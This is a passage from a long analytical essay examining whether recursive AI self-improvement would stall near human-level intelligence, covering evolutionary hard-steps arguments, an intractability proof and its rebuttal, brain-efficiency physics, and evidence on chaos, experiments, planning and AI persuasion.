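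The timing of evolution provides a second test. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where n hard steps all happen in time, their timing is roughly that of n random points in the habitable period, even if some steps are far harder than others. Intelligence appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. On such planets, the chance that all n steps happen by that point is 0.8^n, which is 21% for seven hard steps, 1% for twenty and about two in ten billion for a hundred. So there probably weren't hundreds of hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one has happened in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

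Squark's argument needs only one lucky step, but its timing is a problem. If the step was so unlikely, our ancestors should have had everything else ready for a very long time before it happened. Squark proposes two modules to address this. On this view, an early version of E worked for ages alongside a crude substitute for H. When H arose by chance, it replaced the substitute, and natural selection then quickly improved E to take advantage of it.

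Squark suggested that the step may have required hands, which are about 100 million years old. Trees will survive on Earth for perhaps another 600 million years. If the step could have happened at any time in those 700 million years, the chance of it coming as early as it did was one in seven, which is not low enough to reject the hypothesis. But if H was useful only with something like an ape's brain, which may have existed for only ten million years, the chance falls below 2%. Squark was more confident that a hard step exists somewhere than that it lies between chimpanzees and people.

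Even a design that takes extraordinary luck to find may contain little information. Odds of one in 10^1000 are the odds of guessing about 3,300 bits correctly on the first try, or about six or seven lines of text. Every human genome contains the result, and another commenter pointed out that a few tens of thousands of genes repeatedly grow into a thinking brain without needing luck. H might therefore be almost impossible to find blindly and still be short enough to copy, as Squark's conclusion requires.

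A problem that is hard for evolution may be much easier for an engineer. Most natural selection is for things like resisting parasites rather than for intelligence, and evolution gets stuck on designs that an engineer would abandon. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal brains in a single year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, though their own inputs seem to give at least 10^34. Even at the bottom of that range, a year of computing would take more than ten trillion times the total operations used to train GPT-4, which were about 2 × 10^25. GPT-4 couldn't replace a human researcher, but it could write essays and computer programs, which no nonhuman animal can, so training can produce these abilities without repeating evolution's search.

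### A proof about human-like behaviour

Squark had only a conjecture. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that building an AI that behaves like a person, by learning from data, is intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of situations and of what people might do in them, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, within some maximum length, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If there are 1,000 possible actions and people might take 10 of them in a given situation, chance is 1%, and the program only has to beat that by a non-negligible margin. Ingenia's probability of finding such a program also only has to be non-negligible.

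The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive examples of questions with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program answers every question correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to decide which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 that this problem is intractable (on the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution). The proof then runs as follows:

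1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if the questions were situations and the answers were behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If not, there almost certainly isn't one.
5. This solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. So Ingenia can't have such a method.

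Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be like a human mind. They call today's systems decoys that look human only in undemanding tests.

### What the proof assumes about the data

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the second step. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the proof requires it to learn from *any* source of examples that a computer can generate quickly. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on other sources, so there is no contradiction. For instance, if the answers came from a cipher with a secret key, a short, fast program would get them all right, but nobody could discover that program from the examples. Guerzhoy notes that researchers have known for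 decades that no method can learn from every source of quickly generated examples.

To show how much goes wrong, he replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with the labels on the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection of pictures. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that computers can't learn to label these photographs, although they do it well. It would even show that they can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

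To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would need to define human behaviour mathematically and show that behaviour defined that way is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet have a bias that suits natural images. A method with the right bias may easily learn what a search without it would take impractically long to find.

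A defender could reply that people can carry out any procedure with pencil and paper, including encryption, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people really carry out arbitrary procedures. He adds that learning may become much easier if the data include the procedure's intermediate steps or computer code for it. Neither an AI nor a person could predict the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret list of random numbers, so an AI doesn't need this ability to be like a person.

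Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive to me against the proof, though he doesn't claim that human behaviour is easy to learn, and nobody has proved that it is. But children do learn a great deal of it from a limited number of examples. Since the theorem allows any learning method, we would need to explain how children do this if a version of the theorem covered human behaviour.

Even if the proof were repaired, it might not apply to a self-improvement loop, because the loop needs systems that are good at AI research, whether or not they resemble people. Chess programs, for example, beat people without playing like them.

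### What newer systems add

No test result can refute a theorem about arbitrary sources of data. But van Rooij and colleagues also drew a practical conclusion, that the performance of AI systems can't scale up to situations of real-world complexity. The rise in METR's time horizons counts against this, at least for work on computers. They could answer that completing a task isn't the same as being human-like, and that models still fail half the time on tasks as long as their time horizon. Both points are fair, but if their claim is only about human-likeness, we can't use it to judge whether AI can improve AI. They also write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough, so it's hard to see what evidence could change their minds.

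Squark made a riskier claim in the comments, placing the hard step beyond the AI of the time and citing proving theorems and formulating theories of physics as creative tasks at which such AI failed. In July 2025, a language model from Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems all require proofs. By June 2026, Computational Complexity was discussing whether an AI might soon prove that P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in complexity theory. Squark had expected that developers would need to reverse-engineer the brain, but they got this far without doing so.

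The argument can survive this in a modified form. Language models learn from text that people wrote. If H leaves enough traces in that text, training may have copied it without anyone having to study the brain. In that case developers got H with little effort, but a better H could be as hard to find as ever, and further progress would have to come from E. Even DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned without worked solutions, started from a model trained on human text, so it may have improved only its E while keeping an H copied from people.

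The problem with this defense is that Squark never specified which abilities belong to H, so a defender can attribute almost any improvement to E, even one that takes a system far beyond human ability.

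## Is there a reason for the ceiling to lie near human intelligence?

The arguments about launch and growing difficulty imply that improvement becomes slow or resource-intensive, but not that this happens at the level of one particular species. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, even suggests that minds at exactly the human level would be rare, and that self-improving systems would tend to settle below or above it.

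Suppose the ceiling is equally likely to lie in any of the six orders of magnitude between human skill and a million times human skill. The chance that it lies below twice human skill is then only 5%. The range is arbitrary, but any wide range gives a small chance. So anyone who expects a ceiling near human skill needs a reason for it to be there. One possible reason is that machines get their ability from people. Another is that people are already at a limit that also applies to machines.

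### Copying people

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of texts that people wrote. This training counts any departure from the author's text as an error, even if it is cleverer. A system trained only this way might therefore level off near the ability of the people it copies.

Kosoy calls this an *imitation plateau*, and she has an argument for why imitation might succeed before anything better does. Some learning methods are reliable only if the thing they are learning is simple enough for them to represent in full. With enough computing power, a human mind may be simple enough, but the world as a whole is not. Such a method could fail to learn about the world directly and still learn to copy a person, who can cope with the world. Developers would then have AI close to the human level without knowing how to produce general intelligence in any other way. (In the terms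 of her earlier argument, they would have copied the hard module H without being able to design a better one.)

A model that copies people could still beat them in some ways. It could run faster, or always perform as well as a person does on a good day. Suppose that on each of a hundred questions, 60% of people give the right answer. A model that always gives the most common answer gets all hundred right, while the average person gets 60. But when most people make the same mistake, the model makes it too.

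Kosoy expects the plateau to end when someone finds the missing methods, perhaps with the copies' help, and she accepts that the plateau could be short. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the first copies would probably already work faster than people.

A shortage of data could make the plateau last longer. Competent AI researchers are rare, so there is much less of their work to copy than of ordinary office work. Learning to sustain a long line of thought may also take more examples than learning to finish a short one. Imitation might then automate many jobs but not AI research. A model might also copy what people know without copying how they learn new things over weeks and months. In that case it would level off *below* human researchers, and launch would have to wait for a different method.

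Developers can get past the plateau by rewarding something other than resemblance to people. AlphaGo Zero, for example, became better at the board game Go than any person by playing against itself, without learning from any human games. DeepSeek's R1-Zero got better at mathematics because its developers rewarded correct answers. A won game or a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not any person could have produced it, so nothing in this kind of training makes improvement stop at the human level. Developers now routinely add it after training a model to imitate people, so imitation limits the model less.

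This works less well where answers can't be checked automatically. If people judge the answers, the system learns to produce whatever impresses its judges. It may still surpass them, since recognising a good solution is often easier than finding one. For example, a reader can follow a proof she could never have invented. But nobody can quickly check a ten-year plan for a research institute, and for tasks like that, human examples may remain the best thing to learn from.

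### Is the brain as good as physics allows?

If the brain uses a million times more energy than it has to, hardware could become a million times more efficient after AI has matched the brain. If it is already close to the physical limit, chips that match it will have little room left to improve. Jacob Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency*, argues that it is close to the limit, and that an intelligence explosion would therefore be slower than many people fear. His main estimates are:

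| Measure | Cannell's estimate for the human brain |
|---|---|
| Energy | within about a factor of ten of the minimum for its size |
| Size | 10 to 100 times wider than it strictly has to be, partly so that it can stay cool |
| Speed | about a million times slower than a computer chip, which saves energy |
| Steps | recognises what it sees in about a dozen to a hundred steps, close to the fewest possible |
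| Data | about 10 billion words in a lifetime, against roughly 100 billion for the language model GPT-3 |

The energy estimate starts from the *Landauer limit*, the least energy a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell argues that reliable computing takes closer to 1 electronvolt, and that sending a bit along a wire takes a similar amount for every nanometre. On these figures, the brain's wiring needs up to about 1 watt, and its synapses (the connections between nerve cells) need another 0.1 to 1 watt. The whole brain runs on about 10 watts, so there isn't much waste.

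He explains the brain's slowness the same way. A brain that ran at the speed of a computer chip would need 10 megawatts instead of 10 watts and would be hotter than the surface of the sun.

#### The physics

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a post by the forum user DaemonicSigil, disputes Cannell's energy estimate. A reliable computer may need 1 electronvolt to store a bit, but it can in principle recover nearly all of that energy when it erases the bit. Cannell's figure of about 6,000 electronvolts for multiplying two 8-bit numbers assumes that the computer represents the numbers by varying amounts of charge, as the brain does. With ordinary digital arithmetic, the theoretical minimum for the same multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 19,000 times less.

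Nor does physics set a minimum price for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for free.

Cannell replied that this applies to exotic machines. Every conventional computer turns the stored energy into heat, and so does the brain. A *reversible* computer avoids erasing information and can therefore recover its energy, but it may never be practical, and he says hardly anyone is working on one. He agreed, though, that he should have written "limits for conventional computation".

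That is a large concession if the question is where the ultimate ceiling lies. At 0.02 electronvolts per bit, 10 watts could erase about 16 million bits a second for each of the brain's 200 trillion synapses, but by Cannell's own figures, a synapse is active only about once every two seconds. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), also thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit.

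Other critics found problems even with the claim about conventional machines. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results of a small contest, funded by Cannell and two others, for the best technical arguments about his post. One of the four winners calculated the heat loss in 100 metres of ordinary coaxial cable. A 1-watt signal loses about 0.9 watts as heat along the cable, which can carry about 160 billion bits a second. That comes to less than 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell's lower bound was about 10. The example shows that the bound isn't a law of nature, but not that chips can do as well, because the cable is much too thick to fit on one.

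The organiser had once given a talk in support of Cannell's view, but was "much more skeptical" of it after the contest. He described himself as a layman, though, and picked the winners for bringing new technical arguments rather than for settling the dispute. He still thought many of Cannell's points about trade-offs between speed, memory and energy were sensible.

#### Energy and thought

The contest's announcement, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, sums up Cannell's view that the brain is close to the best possible trade-off for a practical computer that runs on 10 watts. Even if he is right about all the physics, nobody has to run an AI on 10 watts. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, one reader compared brains with birds, which fly a long way on very little food. An airliner uses far more energy but gets from New York to London much sooner.

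Cannell himself estimates that, with the right algorithms, a thousand graphics chips could run a thousand brain-sized minds on about 1 kilowatt per mind, a hundred times what a brain uses. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each mind would cost less than $900 a year. Even ten times that would be small compared with a researcher's salary.

Energy efficiency also doesn't measure the quality of thought. Another commenter asked whether the same reasoning would show that animals' brains are close to the optimum. It presumably would, since a chimpanzee's nerve cells work in much the same way as a person's. But a chimpanzee can't learn algebra, so having a brain close to the physical limit doesn't put people at the top of the scale of intelligence. People also differ greatly in what they achieve with brains that use about the same power. One commenter considered the mathematician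 John von Neumann orders of magnitude more productive than others. Cannell rejected that figure, but energy use couldn't explain even a much smaller difference.

Cannell explicitly leaves out the efficiency of the mind's software, which includes the methods people use to discover theories or design algorithms. He thinks there is limited room for improvement there too, but says that this part of his case is "softer and less quantitative". And he doesn't believe in a ceiling near people. When a critic attributed that view to him, he denied it. His target was the idea that an AI could rewrite its own code and become vastly more capable within hours or days on the hardware it already has. (How far chips are from their own limits is a matter for a later section.)

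### Are people already universal thinkers?

The physicist David Deutsch has a more philosophical reason to doubt that machines could think thoughts beyond us. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he is answering the suggestion that some parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A *universal* computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
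2. Brains are universal in this sense. With pencil and paper, a person can work through any program by hand.
3. So a machine could be ahead of people only in speed and memory.
4. People can get more of both by using computers, just as they have long used pencil and paper.
5. So a machine couldn't understand anything that people are unable to understand.

Even if every step of the argument is right, machines could still far outdo people. A mind that works a million times faster than a person could do a million times as much research in a day, even if a person could eventually have had all the same ideas.

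But "eventually" can mean a very long time. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations for each word it writes. A person doing those operations by hand, at one a second, would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single word. Gwern gives the example of an ant that, with billions of years and whole galaxies of notebooks, could perhaps understand human civilisation. No such ant will ever exist, and most of the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

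Deutsch's suggestion that people can add computers doesn't fully answer this. A computer can store a theory with a million interacting parts and calculate its predictions, but a person who reads the result may be no closer to understanding why it is true or how to improve the theory. A reply to Deutsch in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* concludes that a finite mind's limits of quantity become limits of quality, because its size restricts which theories it can entertain at all. People also can't wipe their brains and load something else, so they may be stuck with the ways of thinking evolution built in.

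A computer can be universal without being very capable. With enough extra memory, a home computer from the 1980s could run any program that a modern supercomputer can, but it would be much less useful in a laboratory. Deutsch knows that universal hardware isn't enough. He thinks that people also have something like the right program, which makes them *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be explained. The mathematics of universal computers doesn't prove this separate conjecture. If it is true, there may be no *kind* of mind above ours, but there could still be minds that find in an afternoon an explanation that would take us ten thousand years.

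### A bound from computability theory

The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann looked for a limit in the theory of what computers can and can't calculate. According to Yampolskiy, Wiedermann concluded that the class Σ₂ of the *arithmetical hierarchy* is an upper bound on human-level intelligence.

The hierarchy sorts yes-or-no problems by how far they are beyond what computers can solve. The bottom level contains problems that some program can always solve, given enough time. The next level, Σ₁, adds the question of whether a given program will ever stop. If it stops, you can find out by running it, but if it never stops, you may wait forever without learning the answer. Σ₂, the level above, also includes harder questions, such as whether a program stops for only finitely many inputs. Even a "yes" can be impossible to confirm by running the program, because you would have to show that it never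 stops on any larger input. No computer, however fast, can answer all the questions in Σ₁ or Σ₂.

Wiedermann concludes that machines won't get past this bound either, since they would need information that nothing can compute. That may well be true, but the bound is far too high to show where self-improvement stops. Two minds can share an upper bound without being equal or even similar, just as a car is much faster than a runner although neither can go faster than light.

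Nearly everything people want from an intelligent machine is at the bottom of the hierarchy. Chess has finitely many positions, so a program can in principle solve it completely. The same is true of finding a proof of at most a thousand pages, or the best circuit with at most a billion parts. Every chess player, from a beginner to the best program in the world, is below Σ₂.

According to Yampolskiy, Wiedermann forecasts that future machines will solve the problems people can solve, but much faster and more reliably. He rules out superintelligence only because he uses the word for machines that exceed the bound. Good or Chalmers would call a machine superintelligent if it did all human intellectual work far better and a million times faster.

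Yampolskiy sketches another abstract argument, which would put the ceiling wherever the loop starts. Suppose a program that can't solve a certain problem rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting was then part of solving the problem, so the original program could solve it after all, which is a contradiction. If this worked, a loop that started at the human level could never rise above it. But the argument counts a program as already able to do whatever it could ever learn to do, which would mean that a child who later becomes a surgeon can already operate.

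### What holds brains back

Human intelligence evolved under constraints that machines don't share. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and the brain has to run on food and be light enough for a person to carry. According to Cannell, the human brain is already three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and it uses about ten times as much power per gram as the rest of the body.

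A data centre can be as large as its owner can afford. Greater size doesn't guarantee more intelligence, since elephants have about three times as many nerve cells as people, and some whales have more in the cortex than people do. How the cells are organised and what they do must matter a great deal. But an engineer who can't find a better organisation can still try adding size, which evolution could do only within narrow limits.

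Signals in the brain travel at up to 100 metres a second, so they take about a thousandth of a second to cross 10 centimetres. A signal in a wire, travelling at half the speed of light, covers 150 kilometres in that time. A machine could therefore be as wide as a small country and still pass signals between its parts as quickly as a brain passes them between its two sides, although sending so much data so far would take a lot of energy.

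Evolution may have little room left to make human brains more powerful. Smaller components could fit more power into the same skull, but Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* describes how human axons, the long fibres that carry signals between nerve cells, may already be at or near the physical limit on how small they can be. This is a reason to think people are close to a ceiling for brains, but it doesn't apply to anything made without axons.

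Slow parts also restrict which methods of thinking are possible. If a brain has to recognise a tiger within half a second, it can't use a method that takes a thousand steps one after another. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared this with calculating the sine of an angle. A programmer who has only two ticks of the computer's clock must look up the answer in an enormous table, but with 200 ticks the program can use a short formula and needs almost no memory. The brain may depend on huge numbers of connections partly because it has no time for long sequences of steps. There may be much better methods that evolution could never have used.

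The length of a life also limits how much a person can learn. Cannell's estimate of 10 billion words per lifetime is generous, since it amounts to five words a second for 64 years without a break. The 11 trillion words used to train Llama 3 would take 1,100 such lifetimes. Models learn much less from each word than people do, so this isn't a thousandfold advantage in knowledge. But most of a person's skill dies with her, while developers can keep a trained model and build on it. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, lists many other advantages machines have, such as working without sleep and editing their own code, but doesn't estimate the size of any of them.

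There is also a reason to expect humans to be near the bottom of the range of intelligence found in civilised species. Our ancestors' intelligence rose over millions of years, while civilisation is only some thousands of years old. If civilisation appears as soon as a species is just intelligent enough for it, then the first species to build one will be about as unintelligent as a civilised species can be, and evolution hasn't had time to make us much more intelligent since. This argument assumes that civilisation began because our ancestors reached a threshold of intelligence, and not because of, say, a change in climate or the slow growth of culture. It also doesn't show how far the ceiling is above human intelligence.

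### What experts have that novices lack

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala asks what makes some people much better than others at a particular kind of work, and whether a machine could have more of it. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from few observations, which actions will best achieve a goal.

He reads the research as showing that expertise consists mostly of good *mental representations*, which let an expert see at once what kind of situation she is in and what to do, while novices laboriously compare their options. He retells the story of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The fire didn't react, the room was too hot, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant didn't know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The real fire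 was in a basement he hadn't known about. When experts meet something unfamiliar and have more time, they simulate it in their heads, for instance by imagining how a rescue harness would pull on an injured person.

Sotala thinks AI could improve on people at both recognising patterns and running simulations. People build their representations through practice, and a firefighter can attend only so many fires. A machine could learn from the records of every fire brigade in the world and keep many more details in mind while it simulated the next few minutes. He concludes that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, though he doesn't say by how much. He accepts that prediction has limits, but sees no reason why people should be especially close to them.

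Sotala's review also suggests where machines might have trouble getting far ahead of humans. Practice helps only if you find out how well you did. It cites a 1992 comparison of professions in which weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots performed well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists performed badly. Forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right. A parole officer may wait years to find out, and never learns what would have happened to the prisoners who stayed in jail. A machine in that job would have more cases to learn from, but it wouldn't know those outcomes either.

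## Do real tasks stop rewarding intelligence above human skill?

A ten-year-old can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and even a far more intelligent mind could then only draw with her. So a task can stop rewarding extra intelligence even if intelligence itself can keep increasing. If most of what people care about were like noughts and crosses, an AI could improve itself far beyond human intelligence and make very little difference.

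Some tasks limit the reward for intelligence because they have a perfect score, involve chaotic systems, or require waiting for experiments. Others are open-ended, and there is always a harder problem to solve.

### Perfect scores

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced a strategy that never loses. Dozens of computers had worked on the problem, on and off, for 18 years. The game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Yampolskiy argues that no further improvement is possible once a game like this has been solved.

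That is nearly right, but a program better at luring people into mistakes could still win more games. The proof guarantees at least a draw, though it doesn't always show how to win after an opponent's mistake.

Marion Tinsley, the best human checkers player, was already close to the ceiling. He lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, and in 1992 he narrowly beat the program Chinook in a title match. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any person, but even a perfect program can only draw with someone who makes no losing mistakes.

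### Chaos

Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the traditional forecast limit of about two weeks to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, halving the initial error keeps a forecast useful for five more days, so gaining 30 days requires measurements 64 times as accurate.

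The real atmosphere may be harder to forecast, because errors grow fastest at the smallest scales. Each halving of the initial error then extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the extensions add up to a finite total, as in Walsh's series. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and it would limit how far ahead anyone could forecast, however small the initial error.

AI has made weather forecasts better and much cheaper. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models beat the best physics-based models on many measures after training on about 40 years of data. An earlier estimate had put the data needed at about 10^30 years. But the forecasts are still useful for only a limited time. One well-known model, Pangu-Weather, stays useful for 9.3 days when it moves forward a day at a time, but only two days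 when it moves an hour at a time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that coarser data let a model learn how small disturbances affect large weather systems without also reproducing the rapid growth of errors in those disturbances.

Nobody knows exactly how far ahead weather can be forecast. Vonich and Hakim took an AI weather model and adjusted the starting conditions of past forecasts to match the weather that followed. The error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. They had to know the later weather to make the adjustments, so this wasn't real forecasting. The same starting conditions also reduced another model's error by 21% at most, so some of the gain came from cancelling the first model's own mistakes. Still, the two-week limit on useful forecasts now looks less certain.

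### Slow experiments

Some questions take a long time to answer, however intelligent the person asking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a conversation with an AI changes people's political views for long. The researchers had to wait five to ten months before asking the participants again, and a more intelligent team would have had to wait just as long.

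But intelligence can reduce the number of experiments. Suppose exactly one of a thousand possible explanations is right, and each experiment takes a month and gives a yes or a no. Testing the explanations one by one takes about 42 years on average. A researcher who designs every experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations needs only ten months. Nobody can reliably do better with one experiment at a time, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities. In this example, good planning makes research 50 times faster, and more intelligence can't speed it up further.

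Someone with a thousand laboratories could get around this limit by testing every explanation at once and finishing in a month, but that takes money rather than intelligence. A researcher might also get around it by ruling out most of the explanations by thought alone. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of Einstein's general relativity, which the observations of the time didn't require and which physicists might otherwise have found much later.

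### Open-ended tasks

Any particular mathematics test has a perfect score, but mathematics as a whole does not. High-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, but by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving extremely hard problems meant for top human experts.

If an AI solved every problem on such a test, its scores would level off, but only because the test had run out of problems. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of unsolved problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra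 solved two problems, or 3%. By late October, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

AI has now solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve, so human skill is not the upper limit in mathematics. If AI solves all 652 problems, mathematicians can pose harder ones.

It is less clear whether the answers will stay as valuable. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that Lean can confirm a proof, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the result matters. A system could keep proving theorems forever while people cared less and less about them. There is little sign of this so far. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days related techniques had solved other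 important problems.

### Long plans in a noisy world

Running a company or a country is more like forecasting the weather than like playing checkers. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argued in 2022 that extra intelligence therefore helps less as plans get longer:

1. The further ahead a plan reaches, the more its results depend on chance and on how other people react.
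2. Beyond some horizon, even the most intelligent planner can't predict better than a simple rule of thumb.
3. So extra intelligence is worth a lot in designing a bridge, and much less in choosing a strategy for the next decade.
4. People will have AI to help them with the short-term work. An AI that makes long-term plans would have to beat *them*, and not people working alone.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run and staffed entirely by AI. They expect the AI chief executive to have at most a small advantage. They say their claims are more likely true than false, but not proven.

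Barak and Edelman argue that if information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. But among Swedish men who took an army entrance test, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, though they earned only a third as much as the chief executives.

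These data couldn't have shown that. The test was scored from 1 to 9 with a standard deviation of 2, so nobody could score more than two standard deviations above average. The scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 for the smallest firms to 0.6 and then 0.85, as one would expect if intelligence matters more when more is at stake. The comparison with doctors suggests that boards look for other qualities too, but it gives us very little evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

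The second step also has a gap, because a planner doesn't have to predict everything. Gwern quotes a saying attributed to von Neumann, that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. A company that can't predict the price of steel can sign a contract that fixes it, and one that can't see ten years ahead can revise its plan every week. Barak and Edelman could reply that these are short-term decisions, so people can use AI for them too. That's reasonable, but then AI would be doing most of the work that decides which company wins.

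### When small advantages are worth a lot

Gwern reconstructs the complexity argument and rejects its two premises about rewards. The fourth premise is that an agent that solves slightly larger problems gets only slightly greater rewards, and the fifth is that slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

In a race, the fastest horse gets the prize even if it wins by a fraction of a second. Similarly, if a shipping company spends $97 for every $100 it earns, better planning that cuts its costs by 1% raises its profit by about a third.

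Small advantages also add up. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% is a third richer after 30 years and about two and a half times as rich after a century. In Gwern's chess example, the best program of 2016 would be expected to score 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If every game ended in a win or a loss, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. According to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the best engines are now rated above 3600. On the same assumption, an engine rated 3600 would win 98.4% of games against peak Carlsen and lose about one match in 26,000.

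Repetition is also a partial answer to Barak and Edelman. A planner who makes the better choice 55% of the time will hardly stand out after one decision, but over 1,001 independent decisions she has a 99.9% chance of being right more often than wrong, because noise tends to cancel out. Repetition doesn't help if chaos has erased her advantage, since her choices are then no better than chance. So the dispute is partly about whether success comes from a few huge bets or from many small decisions with quick feedback.

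However, contests have a ceiling of their own. Going from even odds to winning 99.8% of matches is worth a great deal, but after that there is hardly anything left to win from the same opponent. Winner-take-all contests therefore reward a system for being somewhat better than people, and give it little more for being vastly better. (Against other AI systems, the extra skill would still count.)

Finally, Gwern argues that producing a champion Go player takes millions of children and more than 15 years of training, whereas anyone with the hardware can copy a champion program. Even if each copy is only slightly better than a person, a million of them could have large effects.

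### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman doubted that AI would be much better than people at manipulation, noting that intelligence is of limited use in taking a bone from a dog. Hackenburg and colleagues have since tested persuasion directly in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included debating champions. The champions helped choose the topics, were paid for time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

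| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence.

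So the best human persuaders were well short of the ceiling, at least in short text chats with strangers. But the AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. Under those limits, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. These results don't show that the AI understood people better than the debaters did.

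Most of the effect also wore off. Among the people who answered again months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. AI kept a larger share of its effect, but its lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The smaller lead fits Barak and Edelman's claim about long horizons better than their claim about manipulation. But one conversation is a weak test, since an AI can talk to the same person every week.

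### Forecasting

Predicting world events is a good test of the argument about noise. Barak and Edelman cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises people to skip questions that are easy or hopeless and work on the ones in between, where effort improves the forecast.

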